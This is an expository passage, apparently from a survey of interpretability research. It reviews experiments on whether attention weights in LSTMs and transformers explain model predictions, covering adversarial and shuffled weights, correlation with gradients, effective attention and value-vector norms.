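Two models trained from different random starting points have no natural pairing of heads. Models of different sizes may also have different numbers of layers. When Gao and colleagues compared LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they averaged the heads in each layer and compared the models one quarter of their depth at a time. Averaging makes the numbering of heads irrelevant, but opposite changes in two heads can cancel out.

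Gao and colleagues compared differences in attention with a reference value, the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B that share their training data and strategy and differ only in small details such as separators. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by significantly more than the reference, in LLaMA and in both instruction-tuned families. Instruction tuning changed it by more than the reference only for Vicuna 13B. They concluded that scale has a large effect on attention to plain text and that instruction tuning has a limited one.

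The reference is a better baseline for the effect of instruction tuning than for the effect of scale. The two Vicuna models were fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model, as was Alpaca of that size, so their attention was identical before tuning. The 7B and 13B models share no parameters, and some of the difference between them might also appear between two 7B models trained from different starting points. Comparing two such 7B models would give the right baseline for the effect of scale.

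Gao and colleagues' divergence values also can't be compared with JSDs from other papers. They call their measure Jensen-Shannon divergence, but their printed formula averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions and sums these averages over all the words in a sentence. This measure has no upper limit. For one row of heads A and C in the earlier example, it gives 0.438, while the JSD is 0.105.

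A divergence has no direction either, so it can't show whether attention changed for the better. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested how well each model's attention predicted the eye movements of native English speakers reading the same sentences. They reported each score as a percentage of how well the average reader's eye movements predict an individual's. LLaMA 7B scored 53.0%. LLaMA 13B scored higher, at 55.7%, while Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B scored slightly lower than LLaMA 7B, at 52.5% and 51.9%.

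Wu and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, each in two sizes, on the same sentences. They kept the heads separate and used the best-match method described earlier to compare them between models. They also used a measure that compares all the heads in two layers at once. Different models often had individual heads that behaved alike, even when their complete sets of heads differed.

A search over more heads is more likely to find a close match, and simple patterns such as attending to the previous word can appear in any model. One useful baseline would be to repeat the search while the other model processes a different sentence of the same length. Heads that depend only on position would still match, so any additional similarity on the same sentence would have to come from its content.

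Causal masks also limit how similar two models' attention maps can be. If a BERT head puts half its weight on later words, its JSD from any GPT-2 head must be at least 0.216, because GPT-2 can't attend to those words. The mask therefore causes some of the distance between the two models, even if their heads give the earlier words the same relative weights.

### An LSTM and a transformer on the same task

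The most direct way to compare LSTMs and transformers would be to train both on the same data and examine their attention to the same inputs. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues came close to this in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), where they trained transformers and LSTMs with attention on about 9,700 examples to integrate mathematical functions. In the standard notation, the LSTM solved 98.80% of 2,425 test problems and the transformer 97.48%, a difference of 32 problems.

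Kubota and colleagues analyzed the LSTM with a near-minimal pair, two integrals with the answers $\cos^3 x / x$ and $\cos^4 x / x$. For each token of the answer, they calculated the JSD between the LSTM's two attention rows. It was much larger at the exponent, which is 3 in one answer and 4 in the other, than at the other tokens. They took this as a sign that the model attends appropriately to the constant and follows a general formula.

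If the model copied the exponent from the same position in both inputs, the two attention rows would be nearly identical and their JSD would be small. A large JSD shows that attention at this step depends on which constant is present, but it doesn't show that attention falls on the constant. We would have to look at the attention weights to find out. More pairs would also help, since exponents of 5 and 6 should produce the same pattern if the model follows a formula.

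The transformer analysis used a different integral and a different method. It mapped the 48 encoder heads with MDS and calculated each layer's average entropy. In deeper layers, heads within the same layer tended to be more alike, and average entropy was higher. These results come from a single input. They can't be compared with the LSTM results, because the LSTM analysis measures how attention changes between two inputs, while this one measures how heads differ on one input.

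The mismatch is partly due to the networks themselves. The LSTM has one map, which links each output token to the input tokens. The transformer's encoder has 48 maps, which link input tokens to each other. The attention from the transformer's decoder to its encoder would be a closer counterpart to the LSTM's map, because it also links output tokens to input tokens. But it too has many heads, and researchers would have to choose how to reduce them to one number.

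Suppose that an LSTM puts all its weight on the first of four tokens, while each of four transformer heads puts all its weight on a different token. The comparison then has at least three reasonable answers:

| Method | JSD from the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Use the most similar head | 0 |
| Average the heads, then compare | 0.380 |
| Compare each head, then average | 0.520 |

The two networks could therefore look identical or very different, depending only on the method. Researchers can also compare the two kinds of network without using attention weights. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states of transformers with those of ELMo, a recurrent model that has no attention weights. Researchers can also remove the same token from both networks' inputs and compare how much their answers change, which doesn't require matching heads.

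## Experiments that replace the attention weights of LSTM classifiers

The divergence between two attention maps measures how much the weights differ, but not whether the prediction depends on them. Researchers can test this by overwriting a trained network's attention weights, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and seeing how the output changes. Jain and Wallace did this with the LSTM classifier described earlier. They reasoned that if high weights mark the words responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

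Most of the datasets in these experiments have two labels. SST contains single sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains whole reviews, both labelled positive or negative. The 20 Newsgroups task is to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, and the AG News task is to distinguish business news from world news. Two medical datasets, Diabetes and Anemia, contain hospital discharge summaries averaging around 2,000 tokens.

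In one negative film review, the trained classifier put a high attention weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and produced the same probability. A heat map of those weights would suggest that the word "was" made the review negative.

### Agreement with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The first, the gradient, measures how much the prediction would change if the word's input changed slightly. They held the attention weights fixed when calculating the gradient, because a heat map displays the weights as given. The second, leave-one-out, is the change in the prediction after deleting the word.

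They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is based on the order of every pair of words. If the attention and gradient rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%, the correlation is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The ranges in the table cover the results for both labels.

| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
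| SST | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |

The averaging network replaces the LSTM with a small layer that processes each word separately, so each state contains information from only one word. Its correlations are much higher, which supports Jain and Wallace's hypothesis that the LSTM causes the low correlations because its states mix information from many words.

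Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, and in a review of 179 words most pairs consist of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise in the order of these words could lower the correlation. But the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures still agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either, except in one comparison. Jain and Wallace did not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

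Results from Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the finding of a weak relationship between attention and gradients often depends on the choice of correlation statistic. They argue that Kendall's correlation is misleading here and use Pearson correlation, which depends mainly on the largest values. For ordinary LSTMs, they found correlations with gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.19 on a task of detecting paraphrased questions. The choice of statistic therefore matters a great deal for film reviews, but changing it doesn't produce a strong correlation on every task.

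### Shuffled weights

Next, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and took the median change in the prediction. They measured the change as total variation distance (TVD), which for two labels is the change in probability. For the review with "waste", the median was 0.006. Many other predictions also changed little, including some where a single word had a very high weight.

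A median can hide a minority of shuffles with larger effects. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy instead. Shuffling lowered it from 90.7% to 85.6% on IMDB and from 96.4% to 95.5% on AG News. Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling lowered F1 on IMDB by 13.4 points. F1 is high only when a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Shuffling therefore leaves most predictions intact but makes some of them wrong.

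### The search for adversarial weights

Random shuffles show what typically happens. Jain and Wallace also wanted to know how different the weights could be without changing the prediction, so they searched for adversarial attention separately for each text:

1. Run the trained classifier and store its hidden states, attention weights and prediction.
2. Adjust several new sets of weights to increase their JSD from the original weights and from each other.
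3. Penalise any set whose prediction differs from the original by a TVD of more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers).
4. Among the sets that stay within the limit, report the largest JSD from the original.

The classifier's parameters stayed fixed. For many texts, the search reached a JSD close to the maximum of 0.693, so the new weights were on almost entirely different positions from the original ones. Whether the original attention was concentrated on one word made only a small difference to the JSD that the search could reach.

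Tutek and Šnajder's measurements help explain why the search succeeds. They calculated what an ordinary LSTM classifier would predict if all its attention were on a single position, then averaged over positions in correctly classified texts. The average probability of the prediction was 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST. Many positions on their own would therefore give much the same answer as the full average. On IMDB the average probability was lower, at 0.63, but a long review also has far more combinations of weights that produce the same single number.

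### Why the Diabetes data behave differently

Diabetes was the main exception. For patients the classifier identified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only adversarial weights with a low JSD. For the other patients, very different weights gave the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are reliable signs of diabetes. If a summary contains such a word, moving attention away from it removes the evidence. If it doesn't, the classifier decides based on the absence of evidence, so there is no particular position to attend to.

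This exception also shows a weakness of Kendall's correlation. The correlation between attention and gradients was 0.38 for diabetic patients, about the same as for IMDB reviews, even though the model's predictions for the patients depended much more on the attention weights. When a text has nearly 2,000 tokens, the ranking of a few decisive words has very little effect on the correlation.

Tutek and Šnajder found that every change they made to the attention weights of a trained Diabetes classifier reduced its F1 to 0. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM with uniform attention weights on the same task, it reached an F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.775 for learned attention. A trained network can therefore depend completely on its learned attention weights even though another network can reach most of the same F1 with uniform ones.

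### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests in response to Jain and Wallace. The simplest used an LSTM with uniform attention weights to check whether a task needs attention at all. On AG News, this model had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these datasets are poor tests of whether attention can explain predictions, so they dropped both but kept SST as a borderline case.

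This is a reasonable way to choose datasets for further tests, but it also supports part of Jain and Wallace's argument. A practitioner who trains a news classifier with attention can still draw a heat map, but the map does not show that the network would have worked almost as well without learned weights. The practitioner would need to train a version with uniform weights to find out.

Their second test measured how much attention varies by chance. They trained eight classifiers with different random seeds and calculated the JSD between each one's attention and the original model's. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the weights for texts without the diagnosis already varied considerably between seeds, so the high JSDs that Jain and Wallace found for these texts are less impressive. A high adversarial JSD is more notable on SST, where ordinary retraining changes attention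 little.

### Attention as a guide for a word-level network

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether LSTM attention is useful to a different network. They replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, and they fixed the attention weights for each text during both training and testing. The adversarial weights in the last row come from a trained adversary, described below.

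| F1 | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

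On all four datasets, the word-level network performed better with weights from the ordinary LSTM than with weights it learned on its own. Adversarial weights performed much worse on three of the datasets. On SST, the network with adversarial weights scored below 0.67, the score it would get by labeling every sentence positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter, and that adversarial weights do not capture this.

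Anemia was the only dataset on which adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its cases are positive and that a few words are highly indicative, which makes it hard for an adversary to replace helpful weights. Its adversarial weights were also closer to the originals, with an average JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. Uniform weights already scored 0.873, which left little room for a difference.

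The test shows that LSTM attention is far from arbitrary, but it measures whether the weights are useful for the task, not whether they reflect how the LSTM reached its prediction. The LSTM calculated the weights after processing the whole text, so they can give the word-level network some information about context, which it otherwise lacks. This may partly explain why they worked better than weights the word-level network learned itself.

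### An adversary trained on all inputs

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to the adversarial search is that it has too much freedom. It chooses up to 179 weights for an average IMDB review to match a single number, and it starts afresh for every review. No trained network produced those weights. In their fourth test, they therefore trained a complete second LSTM classifier to imitate the predictions $\hat y_b$ of the original model while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original attention $\alpha_b$. For each text, the loss was

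$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

A higher $\lambda$ gives more importance to moving the attention. Each value of $\lambda$ produces a network with its own average JSD and TVD from the original. Their results for IMDB include the following:

| $\lambda$ | JSD of attention | TVD of predictions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
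| 0.0007 | 0.309 | 0.015 | 0.902 |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot such results as a curve, with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical. A convex curve stays low at first and rises only near the right edge, so attention can change a lot before the predictions do, which supports Jain and Wallace. A concave curve rises early, so even a small change in attention noticeably changes the predictions, which supports using attention as an explanation. A network trained with $\lambda = 0$ already differs slightly from the original, so the curve should be read relative to its starting point.

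Most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's curves were convex. On SST, the JSD could rise from 0.075 to 0.623 while the TVD rose only from 0.032 to 0.038. The curve for the diabetes data was nearly concave, as we would expect from the earlier results. Jain and Wallace's separate searches reached a high JSD at a much lower TVD than the curve, so Wiegreffe and Pinter say those searches considerably exaggerate the effect.

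The trained adversary supports Jain and Wallace more strongly than Wiegreffe and Pinter's summary suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the network with the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4, which for IMDB gives a JSD of 0.405 and an F1 of 0.906. But with $\lambda = 0.001$, the JSD on IMDB was 0.615, or 89% of the maximum, and the F1 was still 0.905. On Diabetes, the F1 stayed at 0.775 with a JSD of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 with a JSD of 0.646, so the attention weights could change less without hurting performance.

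Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that copies the original's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to learn similar patterns in the data and therefore produce similar attention. They also point out that a high JSD doesn't show whether the adversary's map is misleading or a reasonable alternative, unless we know which words would make a good explanation.

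A further complication is that the adversary has its own hidden states. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of adversary for an LSTM classifier. One kept the original model's parameters and changed the attention, and the other was a new network trained from scratch. Both reached a JSD of 0.67 on IMDB. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 with the original parameters but stayed at 0.90 in the new network. Meister and colleagues infer that the new network redistributes information among its hidden states. If so, its attention may fall on "was" because the hidden state there holds the evidence from "waste", and the unusual map could accurately describe how that network works.

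### What an alternative map proves

Jain and Wallace argue that if a map favouring "waste" and a map favouring "was" give the same prediction, we can't conclude from the first map that attending to "waste" caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. The network did calculate one particular set of weights, and an explanation based on them isn't false just because other weights would have given the same prediction.

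Both claims can be true at once. If the LSTM has spread the evidence from "waste" to several positions, including "was", moving attention weight between those positions doesn't change the prediction. The original map correctly shows where the classifier took most of its evidence from, but the classifier would have made the same prediction using other positions. The map therefore doesn't show that the prediction would have been different if attention had gone elsewhere.

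Wiegreffe and Pinter also question whether overwriting the weights is a fair test. They argue that the attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the network, so detaching them breaks the connection that made attention seem explanatory. Jain and Wallace accept that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is strong against treating an adversarial map as an equally good explanation, but weaker against the claim that a prediction didn't depend on the exact weights, since isolating the weights' effect means changing them and holding everything else fixed.

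Adversarial weights have a different limitation as evidence for that claim, because the search selects them for leaving the prediction unchanged. They show only that some large changes have no effect. Shuffling the weights is better evidence about typical changes, and it reduces accuracy more on IMDB than on AG News.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people as a justification for the output, while a faithful one describes what produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an attention map only has to be plausible, it does not matter that other maps exist, and people have to judge the maps. Neither they nor Jain and Wallace collected such judgements.

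Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators 100 IMDB reviews with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked them whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They did the same with bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories.

| | Words judged relevant | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
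| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

On IMDB, the original attention maps usually looked convincing, but replacing them with meaningless ones left most predictions unchanged. So a heat map that looks convincing to people is not evidence that the prediction depends on it. On bAbI, the maps also looked convincing, but the answers did depend on the weights.

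The two original papers agree on a fair amount. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing and confirm that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, which they say should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace don't regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They say that how high a correlation should be is subjective, accept that several explanations may be plausible at once, and limit their conclusions to the few kinds of attention they tested. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an explanation has to rule out alternatives.

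### Tasks with a second text

The contrast between IMDB and bAbI is part of a wider pattern. Vashishth and colleagues replaced the weights in LSTM-style networks for three kinds of task. In SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Multi30k is a translation dataset, and its results are in BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation. The other rows give accuracy in per cent.

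| Task | Original | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Attention matters much more in the last three tasks. Vashishth and colleagues argue that in tasks with a single text, attention acts as a gate that scales each hidden state, so its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In translation and tasks with two texts, the weights also depend on a second source of information.

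But the design of the networks explains much of the difference. In the SNLI and bAbI networks, one of the two texts can influence the output only through the attention weights. Uniform weights therefore remove that text's influence completely, and accuracy on SNLI falls to about a third, the same as guessing among three labels. This shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that the words with the highest weights matter most, since any network would fail if it couldn't use one of its two inputs.

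Translation is a better comparison, because uniform attention still gives the decoder an average of the source sentence. A network trained with uniform attention reached 20.9 BLEU, compared with 1.9 for one whose attention weights were made uniform only after training. Most of the second network's drop in BLEU therefore comes from the sudden change, and a network can partly learn to do without selective attention.

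Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, including one more layer each time. Performance fell substantially, even when BERT classified a single text. This is expected because a transformer uses attention to move information between positions, so shuffling also damages the states that later layers receive.

### LSTMs trained to keep words distinct

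If similar hidden states make attention weights unimportant, training the states to be different should make the weights matter more. Mohankumar and colleagues tested this by training a "diversity LSTM" with a penalty on conicity, their measure of similarity between the states in a text. On IMDB, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

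Shuffling the attention weights now changed the predictions significantly. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states from highest to lowest attention, the decision also flipped sooner than in an ordinary LSTM. Attention to punctuation on Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

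When annotators saw both heat maps for the same text, they chose the diversity LSTM's as the better explanation for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of SNLI pairs and 99.0% of bAbI questions. These preferences show that the diversity LSTM's maps are more plausible. The evidence that they are also more faithful, at least about which hidden states matter, comes from the removal and shuffling results.

Tutek and Šnajder tried instead to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One method, tying, penalises the distance between a hidden state and its word's embedding. Another also trains the LSTM to predict masked words, as in BERT's training. The table shows F1 in per cent, followed in brackets by the change after shuffling the attention weights.

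| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Masked-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |

The new networks reach almost the same F1 but depend far more on their attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder see this dependence as a good sign because fewer alternative attention maps lead to the same prediction. On AG News, for example, tying reduced the average probability computed from a single position from 0.89 to 0.62, so most words are no longer enough by themselves to predict the class.

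Fragility is probably necessary for attention to be a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient, because a prediction can depend strongly on the weight at a position whose state still contains information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder describe their methods as an improvement that is by no means foolproof, and note that most of the datasets have no human labels for the relevant words. The methods also produce new classifiers, so they don't help interpret an ordinary LSTM already in use.

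Adding layers made shuffling the attention weights less harmful. In preliminary experiments on IMDB, shuffling lowered the F1 of an ordinary LSTM by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The better a network mixes information before the attention layer, the less it seems to matter which positions receive attention.

### Sparse attention and a small transformer

Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. A map with few nonzero weights is easier to read, and some researchers have assumed that it also shows more accurately which words matter.

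Meister and colleagues tested this on the LSTM classifier and on a small transformer with two layers of one head each. In both models, they studied the attention that combines the encoder's final states, so the results don't describe the heads inside the transformer. The table gives Kendall correlations with attention on IMDB. The last two columns measure the importance of hidden states instead of words.

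| Network | Words, gradients | Words, leave-one-out | States, gradients | States, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The value of 0.36 for the ordinary LSTM is very close to Jain and Wallace's 0.37. Sparse attention made the agreement with words slightly worse on IMDB, but the correlation with gradients on SST rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues conclude that there is not yet good reason to believe sparse attention makes a model more interpretable.

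In the LSTM, attention agrees much better with the importance of states than with the importance of words. This fits the view that attention identifies which states the classifier uses, but that these states don't correspond neatly to words. The agreement of 0.98 for sparsemax partly follows from how it works, because a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average, so removing it changes nothing.

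The transformer results depend on how word importance is measured. Attention agrees with gradient-based importance much better than in the LSTM, but it agrees less well with leave-one-out importance. The gap between the two measures is even wider on 20 Newsgroups, where the correlations are 0.54 and 0.05. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the two measures largely agreed with each other and disagreed with attention. For this transformer they disagree with each other, so a correlation with only one of them would be weak evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

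Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, also studied hidden states instead of words. They grouped the states by attention rank, so that one group contained the most attended state from every text, another the second most attended, and so on. They estimated how much information each group provides about the output. In a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, which Jain and Wallace mainly used, higher-ranked states tended to be more informative. When the attention values were nearly equal, however, higher-ranked states weren't reliably more informative.

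Wen and colleagues report that attention still tracked the informative states in an adversarial setting based on Wiegreffe and Pinter's, as we would expect if an adversary moves the information to the positions it attends to. But each of their estimates pools the states at one attention rank across a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the most attended state in a particular review decided its label.

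## Why attention weights do not fix what a head contributes

The adversarial searches on LSTM classifiers found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. This is partly because different weights can give the same weighted sum of value vectors, which is also true in transformer heads. Suppose that a head attends to three positions and that each value vector is a single number: 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2, so the rest of the network receives the same number. But the two rows put their weight on different positions, so their JSD is the maximum, 0.693, and their entropies are 0 and 0.693.

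The same thing happens when every weight is positive, as it is after softmax. The rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2. Any two of the four rows differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding a multiple of this vector changes neither the total weight, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, nor the output, because 1×1 − 2×2 + 1×3 = 0.

### More positions than numbers in the output

Brunner and colleagues extended this argument to real heads. They looked for a change $\tilde a$ that someone could add to a row of weights $a$ without affecting the head's output. It has to meet three conditions:

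$$\sum_i \tilde a_i v_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i \tilde a_i = 0, \qquad a_i + \tilde a_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, the second keeps the weights' sum at one, and the third rules out negative weights. If each value vector has $d$ entries, the first condition gives $d$ equations and the second gives one more. A row over $n$ positions has $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions of change remain. The changes that satisfy these equations form a null space. The third condition only limits how far the weights can move, because softmax weights are all positive and a small enough step can't make any of them negative. So when $n > d + 1$, infinitely many rows give exactly the same output.

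BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so a row of attention weights over 128 tokens can change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the row's sum or the head's output. For inputs of 65 tokens or fewer, this dimension count doesn't guarantee any such directions.

The argument proves that alternatives exist, but not that they are very different from the original. If a row puts nearly all its weight on one position, its alternatives may all be nearly identical to it. With the values 1, 2 and 3, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an output of 1, because any weight on the other positions would raise the average. The row (0, 1, 0) has alternatives because 2 lies between 1 and 3. In general, if a row puts all its weight on one position, another row can match its output only if that position's value vector is a weighted average of the others.

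*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also requires that the head could have produced the alternative weights from its own queries and keys. If the keys stay fixed, a BERT head can change its weights only through a query with 64 entries, while matching the output means satisfying 64 equations. With no more unknowns than equations, an alternative is no longer guaranteed. Brunner and colleagues' result therefore shows that a head's output does not determine its weights, but not that the head could easily have computed different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to adversarial weights in LSTMs.

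### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the component of the weights that lies in the null space, and call the remainder effective attention. For the values 1, 2 and 3, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the effective attention (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). These weights still give an output of 2, but they add up to only 0.857, and the largest is at the third position, which had no weight in (0, 1, 0). Effective attention is the same for any two rows with the same output, but it is not a more accurate map of where the head attended.

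Some of its entries can also be negative, so researchers can't calculate its entropy or JSD in the usual way. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, "efficient" attention, which also gives a unique answer but keeps each row a probability distribution.

Clark and colleagues had found high attention to the separator in BERT's middle layers and a sharp peak for punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Both patterns disappeared when effective attention was measured on the same Wikipedia segments. Raw and effective attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as inputs grew longer.

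This dependence on length reflects a limitation of the method, which removes only components with exactly zero effect. In a 50-token input, a separator whose value vector is tiny but not zero would keep all its weight in the effective attention. To detect that case, we need to measure the value vectors.

### Different attention maps for the same brackets

The null-space argument holds a head's value vectors fixed, but models trained separately can also learn different value vectors, which gives them even more ways to do the same task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]".

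To choose the right closing bracket after "[()", a model must identify the last unmatched opening bracket, "[". An obvious way to do this is with a head that attends to that bracket, and some earlier researchers had found heads like this. Such a head's attention row would have an entropy close to zero.

But a head can also solve the task with perfectly even attention. If the value vectors for "(" and its matching ")" are exact opposites, they cancel in the average, leaving only the contributions of "[" and a special start token. These contributions shrink as the number of matched pairs grows, but a normalisation step restores the vector to a standard length. A feed-forward network can then identify which bracket is still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate these languages at any length. The models they trained with attention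 fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate.

They also prove a more general result for two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a model can be optimal at every length only if matched pairs cancel in this way. If each pair left a small remainder, inserting the same pair repeatedly would eventually make the remainders outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket. This requirement applies to the weights and value vectors together, and it allows many attention maps, including ones unrelated to the nesting.

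Wen, Liu and colleagues then checked what ordinary training produces. They trained small transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention maps did not pick out the last unmatched bracket. The maps also varied with the random starting point. On one string of 16 brackets, they calculated the squared Frobenius distance between the maps of models from 40 starting points:

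| Model | Average squared distance between maps |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to bracket type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

They conclude that the standard models' maps tend to be very different, since the distances between them are close to those between random maps. But random rows are usually broad, which keeps Frobenius distances small. Two rows that put all their weight on different brackets would contribute 2, so the total for this string could reach about 30. At a distance of 2.20, the maps are about as different as random broad maps, but they may still overlap a lot. The restricted models also show that a suitable constraint can make the maps of separately trained models much more alike.

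When Wen, Liu and colleagues tested models on longer strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the models in which matched pairs cancelled less completely tended to do worse. Training the models to improve the cancellation raised their accuracy. A relationship between weights and value vectors that no attention map displays therefore helped the models generalise. This is a toy task, and Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that interpretable maps can still emerge, but their results make it unsafe to infer a model's method from one layer's map.

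### The length of the value vectors

A simple way to take value vectors into account is to measure how long each contribution is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

We can measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of by the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the layer's output matrix is applied. Suppose a row has the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1, 4 and 4. The contributions are then 0.09, 0.2 and 0.2, so the position with 90% of the weight contributes the least.

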